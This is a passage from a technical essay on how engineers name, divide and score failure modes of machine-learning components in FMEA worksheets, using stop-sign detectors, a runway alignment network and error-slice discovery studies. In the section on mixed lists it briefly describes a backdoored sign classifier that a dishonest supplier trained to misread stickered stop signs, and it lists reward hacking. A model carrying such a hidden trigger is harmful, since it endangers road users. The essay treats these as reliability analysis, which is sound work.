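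The distinction does affect how the team arrives at its scores. CSET warns against assuming that a model that does well on one type of reliability measure is reliable more broadly, so a low miss rate for deer is no evidence about boars. The team can use its test set to estimate how often the model misses deer, but the set has no boars. Until somebody tests the model on boars, the cautious assumption is that it misses every one, so the team needs to know how often cars meet them. If the fleet meets a boar once in a million miles, the team would enter one miss per million miles.

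## Naming a failure mode by output error, input condition or internal cause

An analyst can name a failure by its output error, its input condition or its internal cause. The missed boar could be entered on the worksheet as "animal not reported", "unfamiliar animal in the road" or "no boars in the training set". All three names describe the same collision, but the choice affects whether the team looks at the output, the road or the data. When the stop-sign detector misses a sign against a low sun, the corresponding names are "stop sign missed", "signs missed in low sun" and "too few low-sun images in training".

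Nobody has much trouble with the equivalent choice for a pump. "Moves less water than required" is the failure mode, sand in the water is a condition that brings it on, and an impeller cast from the wrong alloy is a cause. The three descriptions of the missed sign can be sorted in the same way, and each would make the occurrence score count something different:

| Description | Usual place on the worksheet | What occurrence would count |
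|---|---|---|
| Stop sign missed | Failure mode | Signs missed, out of all signs passed |
| Signs missed in low sun | "Signs missed" is the failure mode, and "low sun" belongs with the causes | Signs missed, out of those approached into low sun |
| Too few low-sun images in training | Cause, at least one step further back | Training sets with this gap, out of all training sets |

Writers on learned models have nevertheless used all three as failure modes, and they had reasons for it.

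### Output errors

In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American body, and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) published a joint FMEA handbook, which carmakers now commonly use. It defines failure modes as failures of a function and lists seven types. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, examined whether the list suits a system that contains a learned model. The last column here applies it to the stop-sign detector:

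| Type | Meaning in the handbook | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| No function | Inoperable, or fails suddenly | Reports nothing at all |
| Partial function | Loses performance | Reports a stop sign as a speed-limit sign |
| Degraded function | Loses performance over time | Misses more signs each month |
| Intermittent function | Starts and stops at random | Finds a sign, loses it and finds it again |
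| Unintended function | Operates without a command or at the wrong time | Reports a sign on an open road |
| Exceeding function | Operates above the acceptable threshold | No clear equivalent for a yes-or-no answer |
| Delayed function | Operates after the intended interval | Reports the sign only when the car is too close to brake gently |

The right failure type depends on the kind of quantity the function delivers. A pump's flow can be slightly low, sink gradually or go too high, but a sign recogniser delivers a category, which cannot vary in these ways. Campean and colleagues therefore dropped "degraded" and "exceeding" for category outputs. If the information gets worse, the result is an incorrect value, which they class as partial function.

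This is right for a single answer, but a miss rate can rise gradually even when each answer is only right or wrong. ECSS (2024), the body that writes standards for European space projects, gives the example of an image sensor that wears out until its pictures are too dark for a program to find the craft it should dock with. The AIAG and VDA handbook by convention assigns a wrong input to the preceding function, so the degradation would go in the sensor's row. That doesn't work if the sensor is fine and the road authority has introduced a new sign design. A team that tracks the fleet would then see the detector's performance decline and might reasonably want to call it "degraded".

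Campean and colleagues also added an eighth type, "early function". Without it, engineers have to classify an output that comes too soon as another type. They would call an early categorical output unintended. They might call an early continuous output intermittent if the level rises for a moment, or unintended if nothing should have been running, so two teams could classify the same event differently. The new type reduces that risk and prompts engineers to ask whether an early output could do harm. For example, if a cruise control applies a lower speed limit 300 metres before the sign, the car may slow down where the traffic behind does not expect it.

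Late outputs are harder to classify. Campean and colleagues call a correct but late answer intermittent if the system can compensate for the delay, and no function if it cannot. Avižienis and colleagues had suggested grading delays by their consequences. Campean and colleagues object that engineers would then judge the effect while still naming the failure mode, which could bias their judgment of the effect. They want the specification to state the target time and the grades of delay. For the stop-sign detector, the team might write that a first report between 67 and 40 metres is delayed and that anything later counts as no report. Those distances come from how hard the car would have to brake, so someone still has to think about effects, but only once, before the analysis starts.

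The scheme is ambiguous about a missed sign. In Campean and colleagues' comparison with the categories of Avižienis and colleagues, an absent output is "no function" and an incorrect one is "partial function". A detector that misses a sign returns an empty list of boxes, which could count as an absent output or as the incorrect answer "no sign here". The braking program can't distinguish a crashed detector from an empty road either, because it receives no boxes in both cases. The developers could remove the ambiguity by making the detector send an explicit "no sign" message for every frame in which it detects no sign. A missed sign would then be an incorrect output, and only a missing message would be "no function".

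Campean and colleagues tried the list on a cruise control, already sold by some carmakers, that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed. Drivers had complained of sudden hard braking when the system read a limit that was too low, and of missed signs that left the car breaking the law. They ignored existing designs and treated the sign recogniser as a box that takes in camera images and outputs the speed limit, which is a category, and the distance to where the limit starts, which is a continuous quantity in metres. The recogniser also has to finish processing one image before the next arrives, so processing time shows whether an output is early or delayed.

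They listed the failure types for each output separately and then combined the lists. "Exceeding function" applies to the distance, because the recogniser can read the right limit and place it too far ahead, but it does not apply to the limit. They treated the two outputs as independent because the distance can be right when the limit is wrong. A blurred sign may well cause errors in both, and they accept that a team would then have to allow for the correlation.

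The case shows that engineers can apply the list to a system with a learned component, but not that the list helps them find more failures, because Campean and colleagues neither compared it with another list nor continued the analysis to effects and scores. The list's main attraction is that a team can write these rows before anybody has decided to use a neural network. The rows would be the same for a program that matched signs against stored templates, so they don't identify where the network is weak.

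### Input conditions

Road-safety engineers often describe a weakness by the circumstances that expose it. ISO 21448, the standard on safety without malfunction, has the term "triggering condition" for this, and Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains how it fits learned models. He writes the safety requirement as a contract. For every input *x*,

A(*x*) ⇒ G(*x*, M(*x*)),

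where A is a set of assumptions about the road and the car, M(*x*) is the system's output, and G is a guarantee about that output. The guarantee might be that the system finds any stop sign within 80 metres. A named condition is useful here because the team can move it out of A. If low sun breaks the guarantee, the developers can withdraw the promise for low sun, and the carmaker then knows that it needs something else in those conditions.

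In the earlier invented example, 2% of approaches are into low sun, and the detector misses 20% of signs on those approaches but only 0.1% on the others. The car could slow down at every mapped junction when the sun is low and ahead, which it can work out from the time, its position and its heading. It would sometimes slow down unnecessarily when clouds hide the sun, but it wouldn't need to recognise glare in the image. The name "stop sign missed" wouldn't have led the carmaker to this precaution, because it leaves out the condition in which misses are more common.

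Conditions can also be tested. A study that engineers at GE wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, includes an example. The imagined system keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown. A small network looks at a camera image and estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. The images came from a flight simulator under four conditions. The developers trained one network for each condition and another on all the images. The table gives their errors, as the mean squared error added over the two outputs, so lower is better:

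| Condition | Training images | Network trained on this condition only | Network trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 44,786 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 44,879 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 44,544 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Night | 45,118 | 21.6 | 15.7 |

The combined network's average error over the whole test set is about 6.4. That average would hide a weakness that the developers could see once they split the results by condition. The error at night was four to six times as large as in the other conditions, so an airline could, for example, avoid using the system at night.

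One objection to naming failure modes by input condition is that the list of conditions never ends. Hawkins's six conditions for a road-sign detector already make 1,728 combinations, and they don't include dirt on the lens, a boar or a hearse with a red wreath. Burton adds that black-box tests can uncover unknown triggering conditions, but that the complexity of the road and the nature of the model limit how much such tests prove about the remaining conditions. Methods that search test data for failure regions help, but they find only what the data contain.

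The other objection is that low sun is an input condition, not a way of failing. In the example, the detector finds 80% of signs in low sun. If "low sun" is the failure mode, it's unclear whether it occurred on every approach into the sun or only on the one in five where the detector missed the sign. The same condition can also produce opposite errors that need different severity scores, since glare may make the detector miss a real sign or mistake a shop window for one.

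The AIAG and VDA handbook includes conditions in its model of a function, which lists "noise factors" (outside influences that the designers don't control) alongside the inputs and outputs. Engineers use noise factors to look for causes, but don't need them to say how the function failed.

### Internal causes

Burton places the trigger in a longer chain, adapted from Avižienis and colleagues. Limitations in the training data or the network's architecture cause an insufficiency in the model. A triggering condition exposes the insufficiency, and the model gives an erroneous output. Software after the model may catch the error, for example by comparing the output with a second calculation. In Burton's account, a safety-related failure occurs only if that software compensates too little, so that the error can lead the system to act unsafely.

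For the detector, the chain begins with a limitation, the shortage of low-sun images, which causes its weakness against glare. If the detector loses the sign for two frames and a tracking program fills the gap, Burton would record an error but no failure. UL's missing-animal example, which illustrates ISO/PAS 8800, has a similar chain that starts one step earlier, with the people who failed to ask for pictures of the animal.

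In an analysis like FMEA, Burton would use the insufficiencies as the failure modes. The team would then look for their causes and judge how well each safety measure works. Measures taken during development, such as collecting more images, act on the causes, while measures in operation, such as a plausibility check, stop the remaining errors from doing harm. This focuses the team on what the developers can repair. But an insufficiency is a lasting state of the model, like a crack in an impeller, and the team can observe it only through the outputs. A claim that the model is weak against glare therefore has to rest on a count of missed signs.

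Other engineers analyse how the model is developed. Carmakers already use a variant called process FMEA in their factories, where the rows are steps such as welding or painting instead of parts. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues at the self-driving company Torc Robotics and the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland, applies this variant to machine learning. It divides development into eleven steps: requesting, collecting, ingesting, validating and preprocessing data, then training, tuning, analysing, deploying and validating the model, and finally analysing feedback from use. It lists potential failures and known remedies for each step, and a team scores the failures for severity, occurrence and detection as usual.

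The shortage of low-sun images could come from several of these steps. Perhaps nobody requested such images, or somebody did but the drivers recorded only around midday. Schmitt and colleagues list these as incomplete requests and incomplete collection, and they also mention data that go out of date as the seasons change. Later, a test set with no low sun would give the team false confidence, a problem Schmitt and colleagues list under validation. Each of these problems needs a different repair, but the name "stop sign missed" would cover them all. A team can also use the list as a checklist before anything has gone wrong. Schmitt and colleagues have not yet shown that it helps in practice, and they leave a worked demonstration to future work.

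A factory welds thousands of joints, so a team can base its occurrence score on a count of the bad ones. A team that builds a detector may collect data once for each release, so its occurrence score for "too few low-sun images" can only be a judgment of how likely such an oversight is.

The more serious objection is that nobody can tie a fault in the data to one output. Suppose the team adds low-sun images and retrains, and the new detector detects the sign the old one missed. That doesn't prove the shortage caused the miss, since training can produce a different model even from the same data, as Salay and colleagues noted. The team would have to train several detectors with the extra images and several without, and compare their miss rates in low sun. If the rate fell from 20% to 12%, the shortage would account for about two in five of the low-sun misses, but nobody could identify which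 misses it caused.

The runway networks show that a plausible cause can be wrong. Results were poor at night even though the training set held slightly more night images than any other kind, and the network trained only on night images did worse at night than the one trained on everything. The developers had shrunk each image to 8 by 16 pixels, which perhaps leaves little of the runway visible in the dark, but Paul and colleagues did not investigate the reason. Recording the failure mode as "insufficient night data", the obvious guess, would have led the team to collect more night images.

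Interpretability research tries to work out what the values inside a network stand for. It could supply a better link if it showed which internal feature went wrong in a particular miss. In 2024, ECSS expected that methods for explaining and verifying networks would eventually let critical AI functions run without separate safeguards. The runway study, published in July 2026, had no such link. Paul and colleagues write that it is not always possible to identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements, and they leave open whether explanations of a network's design can support their safety argument.

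### Lists that mix the three

Published lists of failure modes often combine all three kinds of name. One of the best known came from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. In Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, there are eleven failures that an attacker brings about and six that happen without one. The six are:

| Entry | What the name describes |
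|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Behaviour together with its cause, a reward that doesn't match what the designers wanted |
| Side effects | Behaviour: the system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal |
| Distributional shifts | Input condition: the surroundings differ from those the system can handle |
| Natural adversarial examples | Inputs that people found by searching for ones the system gets wrong |
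| Common corruption | Input condition: tilted, zoomed or noisy images |
| Incomplete testing | Process cause: nobody tested the system in realistic conditions |

Researchers trained a sign classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit only when the sign has a special sticker on it. The output error is the wrong category, the input condition is the sticker, and the internal cause is the hidden rule that a dishonest supplier put into the network during training. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify this attack by its cause, as "backdoor machine learning". An analyst who knew only that a sticker had fooled the car might file it under another entry on their list, for physical objects made to mislead a model.

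The example for incomplete testing is a stop sign that the wind has knocked over. A detector that reports no sign is arguably right, but the car still drives into the junction. This fits their definition of unintended failures, in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Misreading a noisy photograph doesn't fit, unless "formally correct" means only that the network computed the output its weights determine.

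The list was meant to give developers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary, and overlapping entries do little harm for that purpose. But Microsoft also linked the attacks to a scale for rating the severity of each vulnerability, and its engineers used the list to look for threats to their systems. Overlap matters more when people rate and count the entries.

The draft of ECSS's *Machine learning qualification handbook* (2023) was written for FMEA itself. Its sample worksheet, for a function that calculates a pressure, lists six failure modes. One is an incorrect realisation of the function. The other five concern inputs or outputs: too much data, too little data, an incorrect value, a value out of range and a value of the wrong type. In the draft, "incorrect value" means one supplied by the previous processing step, and the carmakers' convention would attribute that failure to the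 previous step. If a faulty sensor sends a wrong reading and the model calculates a wrong pressure from it, the event could appear in one row for the sensor and two for the model.

The draft assumes that the training phase has no safety relevance of its own, so it restricts the FMEA to operation and treats the model as the lowest unit of software. It also excludes environmental influences. These exclusions keep training faults out of the failure-mode column, but they also leave nowhere to record low sun.

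A worked example later in the same draft separates the kinds more clearly. A learned model estimates a lunar lander's height, and the estimate is used to time the firing of the engines. The failure modes are firing too late, which would probably cause a crash, and firing too early, which wastes fuel. The example lists a broken sensor and height values that were rare in the training data as reasons. "Too late" and "too early" are the delayed and early functions of Campean and colleagues, although none of the six rows in the sample worksheet concerns timing. The final version, ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), keeps the example.

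The runway study uses different kinds of names for failures at different levels of the system. It assesses each function for two types of failure, loss and undetected error. For the whole system, these are loss of steering and incorrect steering. For the perception subsystem, they are loss of correction data and misleading correction data. One level further down, the two entries for the network are "robustness failure" and "out-of-distribution". Here the output errors are listed in the effects column. The effect of the first entry is "incorrect lateral correction parameters", and the effect of the second is no output, because a filter has blocked the unfamiliar image.

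The "Robustness failure" row combines all three kinds of name. The input condition is ordinary noise, the cause is that the training data left out such noise, and the effect is a wrong estimate. The two names also don't cover the weakness found in testing. The night images were undistorted, and they were familiar because the network had trained on 45,000 of them, so a wrong estimate at night fits neither entry. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete, and their text does count a wrong output on an ordinary new image as a failure condition.

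Their safeguard for that case is to use three cameras with three networks and raise an alarm when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. But networks trained on the same data could all make the same error at night, and then the alarm would not go off. A row for "incorrect estimate", with night as a condition, would have prompted the team to ask about this.

### Double counting and how to avoid it

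Suppose a fleet passes 100,000 stop signs, with the same invented rates as before. It approaches 2,000 of them into low sun and misses 400, and it misses 98 of the rest, for a total of 498. The retraining experiment suggested that two in five of the low-sun misses, or 160, are due to the shortage of images. A worksheet that uses all three kinds of name as failure modes would have these rows:

| Row | Misses counted |
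|---|---|
| Stop sign missed | 498 |
| Signs missed in low sun | 400 |
| Too few low-sun images in training | 160 |
| Total | 1,058 |

The total is more than twice the number of signs that the fleet missed. If the team adds the images and retrains, all three rows improve, and the team may report three reduced risks when it has reduced one. Entering each miss in only one row would avoid the inflated total, but then the 400 misses would go under low sun, and "stop sign missed" would show 98. Anyone who read only that row would think the detector missed about a fifth as many signs as it did.

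Counting an event twice changes the ranking when the worksheet estimates how often each failure occurs. The ECSS draft advises teams to set the probability of a software failure to its highest level unless they can prove a lower one mathematically. The ranking then depends only on severity, so double counting doesn't affect it.

A team can avoid the problem by reserving the failure-mode column for what the item delivered, compared with what its function requires. To test an entry, the team can ask whether somebody could have written it after seeing only the output and the road, without knowing about the weather records or the training data. "Stop sign missed" passes. "Missed because of glare" doesn't, so the glare moves to a separate column for triggering conditions. The shortage of images moves to a second worksheet, in which the items are steps of the training process:

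| Column | Detector worksheet | Training worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Stop-sign detector | Data collection |
| Failure mode | Stop sign missed | Low-sun images not collected |
| Triggering condition | Low sun behind the sign | None |
| Cause | Weakness against glare | Drivers recorded only around midday |
| Effect | Car enters the junction without stopping | Detector is weak against glare |
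| Occurrence | Signs missed, out of signs passed | Judgment for each release |

The effect on the training worksheet is the cause on the detector worksheet, just as the motor's failure caused the pump's. The two occurrence scores measure different things, so it doesn't make sense to add them. By the same reasoning, bad maintenance is the failure mode of a step in the maintenance process, not of any part of the pump, just as poor data collection is the failure mode of a step in training.

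Schmitt and colleagues' template would need minor changes to follow this rule. In their text, they describe "poor handling of missing values" as a potential failure of the preprocessing step, but in the template they list it as a cause of the failure mode "insufficient data processing". The failure-mode column's heading refers to the model, although its entries belong to process steps. They also match their causes column to the effects column of an ordinary process FMEA.

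Conditions can overlap. If a branch half covers a sign that also stands against the sun, the miss belongs under both conditions. The team can report a miss rate for each condition, as the runway developers did for night and morning, but it should base the occurrence score on the total number of signs missed. When the team doesn't know what triggered a miss, it should leave the condition blank. In the example, that applies to the 98 signs missed outside low sun, which include every miss whose trigger nobody has thought of yet. A worksheet that listed only known conditions would have no row for them.

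## How finely to divide failure modes

A team can enter "stop sign missed" on its worksheet once, or once for each condition in which the detector misses signs. Either way, the failure-mode column lists only output errors, because the condition has its own column. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) describes the usual FMEA procedure in six steps, none of which specifies how finely to divide a failure mode. The team has to decide, and its choice can change which rows look urgent even though the detector is the same.

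### One hundred missed signs

Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet passes 10,000 stop signs and the detector misses 100. The team sorts the encounters into clear daylight, rain at night and signs that are partly hidden, and no encounter belongs to two of these groups. It gives every miss a severity score of 8 and a detection score of 6. Its occurrence score is 4 for rates from 0.1% to 0.5%, 6 for rates up to 2%, 8 for rates up to 10% and 9 above that. The team can work out each rate from the signs passed in that condition or from all 10,000:

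| Row | Signs passed | Signs missed | Rate within the condition | RPN | Rate over all encounters | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% | 192 | 0.18% | 192 |
| Night rain | 500 | 20 | 4% | 384 | 0.2% | 192 |
| Sign partly hidden | 500 | 62 | 12.4% | 432 | 0.62% | 288 |
| All conditions in one row | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 288 | 1% | 288 |

If the company acts on every row with an RPN above 200, a team with one row has to act on all missed signs. A team with three rows has to act on night rain and hidden signs if it counts within each condition, but only on hidden signs if it counts over all encounters.

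The team could then divide the hidden signs into four equal groups, according to whether a branch, a parked lorry, another sign or snow hides them. Each group has 15 or 16 misses, or about 0.16% of all encounters, so each scores 4 for occurrence and has an RPN of 192. No row on the worksheet now has an RPN above 200, though the detector still misses 62 hidden signs. If the team instead calculated the miss rate within each condition, all four rows would keep a rate of about 12% and an RPN of 432, so the division would turn one urgent row into four.

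Adding up the RPNs doesn't help either. Counted over all encounters, the total is 288 for one row, 672 for three and 1,152 for six, although the misses add up to 100 however the team divides them. The total grows because the occurrence score falls much more slowly than the rate. A row with a quarter of the misses still scores 4, compared with 6 for the original row. It is safe to read a higher RPN as a greater risk, as Shefa and Topcu do, only for rows that a team has divided in the same way.

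The 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook replaced the RPN with an Action Priority table, which assigns a priority to each combination of the three scores. This avoids the multiplication but has the same weakness, because the team still looks up each row of the analysis separately. Splitting a row gives each new row a lower occurrence score, so the priority drops wherever the table ranks an occurrence of 4 below an occurrence of 6 at the same severity and detection.

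With either method, a simple precaution is to add up the misses from all rows that have the same effect, and score the total, before comparing anything with a threshold. The missed signs then have an RPN of 288 whether the worksheet lists them in one row or six.

### Occurrence within a condition or over all use

Counting over all encounters shows how much each condition contributes to the total number of misses. A team that wants to prevent as many misses as possible would start with hidden signs, which account for 62 of the 100. Counting within a condition shows how the detector performs in that condition. The detector is 20 times as likely to miss a stop sign on a wet night as in daylight, but the two rows have the same RPN of 192 when the team counts over all encounters.

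That equality can hide harm to a small group of people. Kästner's train detector has a 100% miss rate for wheelchair users, but this failure would have a low occurrence score over all encounters because few involve a wheelchair.

The miss rates within each condition also carry over to a new market better than the overall rate does. In a region where 20% of encounters happen in night rain and 5% involve hidden signs, weighting the three rates as in the low-sun example gives an expected miss rate of about 1.6%. A team that had recorded only the overall 1% could not have calculated this.

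But an analyst can always raise the rate within a condition by narrowing the condition around the misses. In the extreme case, each missed sign gets its own row ("the sign on Mill Lane at 5.40 p.m. on Tuesday"), the detector misses one sign out of one, and 100 rows each have an RPN of 432. So the rate over all encounters is the better basis for the occurrence score, but the team also needs the rate within the condition to decide whether the car needs extra protection there or the carmaker should exclude the condition from the intended domain.

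### How much data each row needs

Twenty misses in 500 encounters is a rate of 4%, but another 500 encounters would probably give a slightly different number. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals, gives a 95% interval of 2.6% to 6.1%. Every rate in that range scores 8 on the team's scale. If the team divides the 500 encounters into ten kinds of rain and finds 2 misses in 50 for one of them, the observed rate is still 4%, but the interval is 1.1% to 13.5%. The occurrence score could then be 6, 8 or 9, and the RPN for that kind of rain could be 288, 384 or 432.

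Proving that a rate is low is even harder. If a team sets its limit of 0.2% separately for each condition, it needs 1,500 signs without a miss in each one. For a condition that makes up 5% of encounters, collecting that many examples through ordinary driving takes 30,000 signs, or 60,000 miles at 500 signs per 1,000 miles. The team can collect these examples faster by sending cars out on wet nights, but it can't easily do so for every combination of conditions.

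Fine division also produces apparent weak spots by chance. A detector that misses 1% of signs in every condition has no weak spots. But if someone divides 10,000 of its encounters with signs at random into 1,000 groups of ten, about 96 groups will contain at least one miss and so show a miss rate of 10% or more. An analyst who looked only at those groups would count about 96 failure modes, and could probably think of an explanation for several of them.

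### Finding failure regions from data

The team in the example knew its three conditions in advance. For misses that it can't explain, it has to search the data for failure regions, which machine-learning researchers call error slices. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) gives a formal definition. With ℓ as the loss, a number that grows with the size of the error, a group *S* is an error slice if

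E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*) | *S* = 1] > E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)] + ε,

so the average loss inside the group exceeds the overall average by more than a margin ε. The group should also be as coherent as possible, so that people can interpret it. The search needs images that the developers did not train on, because a network usually fits its training images almost perfectly.

The analyst chooses the margin ε, which partly determines how finely failures are divided. In the stop-sign example, where the overall miss rate is 1%, both night rain and hidden signs are error slices with a margin of 2 percentage points, but only hidden signs are with a margin of 5.

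#### Grouping by shared error

An early method treats such groups explicitly as failure modes. Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018), in *Fibres of Failure*, took a network that read 99.05% of 10,000 handwritten digits correctly and gave it copies of the same images in which they had flipped about a quarter of the pixels at random. Its accuracy fell to 40.45%. They then sorted the errors as follows:

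1. They scored each image by the probability that the network gave to the true digit, so that a low score meant a large error. They also used the true digit itself, the probability of the predicted digit and one summary measure of the network's internal values.
2. They cut each of these scales into overlapping intervals and put images that fell in the same intervals together.
3. Within each set, they clustered images that had produced similar internal values in the network.
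4. They drew a graph with a point for each cluster and a line between any two clusters that shared images, which can happen because the intervals overlap.
5. They looked for tightly connected parts of the graph with similar errors, and kept a part as a failure mode if it had at least 15 images and an accuracy below 99.05%.

They reported 39 failure modes. Repeating the analysis on five overlapping samples of the data gave 41 four times and 37 once, so the number was fairly stable for one choice of settings. Three of the failure modes concerned the digit 5, and in all three the network leaned towards 8, often because the noise seemed to close an open loop. In one the network still gave 5 a fair probability, and in another it often suggested 2 or 3.

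Carlsson and colleagues used the groups to correct some of the network's errors. They trained simple classifiers to recognise the images in each failure mode, then replaced the network's answer with that group's true digit. Accuracy on new noisy images rose from 41.14% to 60.47%. This works only if all the images in a group have the same true digit, which they had ensured by using the true digit as one of the scales for grouping images. That choice also increased the number of groups, because no group could contain both 5s and 3s.

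Thirty-nine rows would be hard to justify on an FMEA worksheet, because all the errors had one triggering condition, noise, and a single check that rejected noisy images would deal with most of them. Carlsson and colleagues also applied the method to a model that predicts the temperature of steel furnaces, and found groups in which its predictions were consistently almost 100°C too high or too low. These groups would deserve separate rows if overheated and underheated steel cause different problems.

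#### Hidden subgroups in medical imaging

In medicine, diagnostic labels can hide a failure region. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, point out that developers usually train a model on a short list of diagnoses, while a single diagnosis can cover cases that look quite different. A model that does well on the common kind and badly on a rare one will still have a good average score. The paper calls this hidden stratification and reports that performance on clinically important subsets could differ by up to 20%.

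Hidden stratification, where a model does poorly on subclasses that its labels don't distinguish, can be measured in three ways. In schema completion, people add the missing subclasses to the labels and measure the model's performance on each one. In error auditing, somebody looks through the model's errors for a pattern. In algorithmic measurement, a program clusters the images and researchers compare error rates between clusters. Schema completion gives the most clearly defined failure modes, but only for subclasses that a doctor thought of. The other two methods can find unexpected patterns, which somebody then has to interpret.

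Later work has found limits in all of these. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), failures often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups, and developers' records do not always match the groups that matter to patients. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that hospital records can't reveal a weakness that depends on unlogged properties of the image signal. Clustering the network's internal values may not reveal it either, because developers train networks to ignore nuisances such as differences in image acquisition. Two X-rays from different machines might then fall in the same cluster even if the model makes more errors on one machine's images. A team working on stop-sign recognition would have similar trouble with dirt on the lens, which weather records don't mention.

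#### Automatic search with descriptions

Domino, a method published in 2022, adds a description to each group. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and phrases as points in one space, with each image close to the phrases that fit it. Domino groups nearby images on which the tested model makes similar errors, then reports the phrases closest to each group. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) reports that such descriptions can be nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

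HiBug2 therefore reverses the order. A general-purpose AI model labels every image with attributes, such as how sharp the image is or how cluttered the background, and a program then checks combinations of up to a few attributes. It keeps those that have at least 10 images and on which the tested model scores at least 0.2 below its overall average. The result is easy to read, but the number of combinations grows very fast. Chen and colleagues found the search still practical with 72 attributes, which would give about 3.8 million combinations of three if each attribute had four possible values.

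Chen and colleagues searched 2,481 images for error slices in four detectors of cars and pedestrians, and found between 2,014 and 4,808 slices per detector. Some detectors therefore had more error slices than there were images. The slices overlap heavily, and most would have to be merged before anyone could fill in a worksheet from the list.

### Whether the groups are real

Agreement between models is some evidence that these groups did not arise by chance. The four detectors' worst tenth of error slices overlapped by 86% on average, compared with 31% for three image classifiers. Chen and colleagues concluded that the detectors shared failures caused by the difficulty of the task. However, all four detectors were tested on the same images, so a group of ten that happened to contain several very hard photographs would have scored badly with every detector, even if the group's description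 had nothing to do with the difficulty.

A better test is to write down what the group has in common and check the claim on other images. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) did this with 15 computer science students in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*. The paper's example is someone who looks at a group of dash-cam photographs and concludes that a detector misses stop signs in snow. If this is wrong, the company may spend a winter collecting snowy images unnecessarily.

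The students saw groups of up to 20 photographs from a model that detects everyday objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, a student wrote down where the model seemed to do badly. The researchers then looked for other images that matched the description and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

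| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The study covered one model and five kinds of object, so the percentages may not hold for other models or objects. Two other findings matter more for an FMEA.

Groups that looked coherent were no more likely to have correct descriptions. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the methods search for errors. A student may see a clear pattern in a group, such as broccoli on pizza, because the group contains the pictures of it on which the model failed and leaves out those on which it succeeded.

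The three students who described each group also often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and for 30% of the groups all three descriptions differed. Two FMEA teams with the same data and software could therefore list different failure modes, even before they disagreed about any score.

#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to build the check into the search. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model propose weaknesses in ordinary words, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model scores from 0 to 1 how well each object in the test images fits the description. If the weakness is real, the error rate should rise with the score. They rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend, and could reach no conclusion about cars almost completely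 hidden by trees because there were too few examples. A fixed limit on the error rate would have given no reason to treat these two cases differently.

To test the method, three experienced researchers wrote 42 descriptions of known weaknesses in object detection and segmentation (which marks an object's outline instead of a box), and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the detection part, GH-ESD produced 102 descriptions, 74% of which corresponded to a known weakness, while HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of attributes, 36% of which did. GH-ESD covered 90% of the known weaknesses and HiBug2 covered 71%. The shorter list did better on both measures partly because attributes such as "bicycle" and "hidden" don't record what is hiding the bicycle.

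There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The AI model that judged whether a description matched a known weakness had also helped write GH-ESD's descriptions. Zhang and colleagues had also replaced the detectors' errors outside the known weaknesses with correct answers, so a method could get no credit for finding a real weakness that the three researchers had overlooked.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes inside the model. It uses a network that first predicts human-named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then works out the species group from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes only the misclassified images and groups them by which concepts the network got wrong or right. On four data sets with known weaknesses, between 78% and 100% of the ten most typical images in its best-matching groups belonged to the known weakness, compared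 with between 41% and 86% for Domino on the same networks. The method needs a network of this kind, and somebody or something has to label the concepts in the training images.

Judging a method by its ten most typical images can also make it look better than it is. On photographs of land birds and water birds, 53% of Domino's ten most typical images from an ordinary network belonged to the known weakness, but only 5% of the whole matched group did. An FMEA team that calculated a miss rate from the whole group would mostly be measuring images outside that weakness.

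Tests of the same method can also give different results. Zhang and colleagues list a score of 100% for Domino on the same bird photographs. One difference in setup is that Konforti and colleagues drew their images from the training set, where the difficult combinations (a land bird in front of water, or a water bird on land) are rare. Rare groups are harder to find, and groups that cause accidents may well be rare too.

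### The case for one broad row

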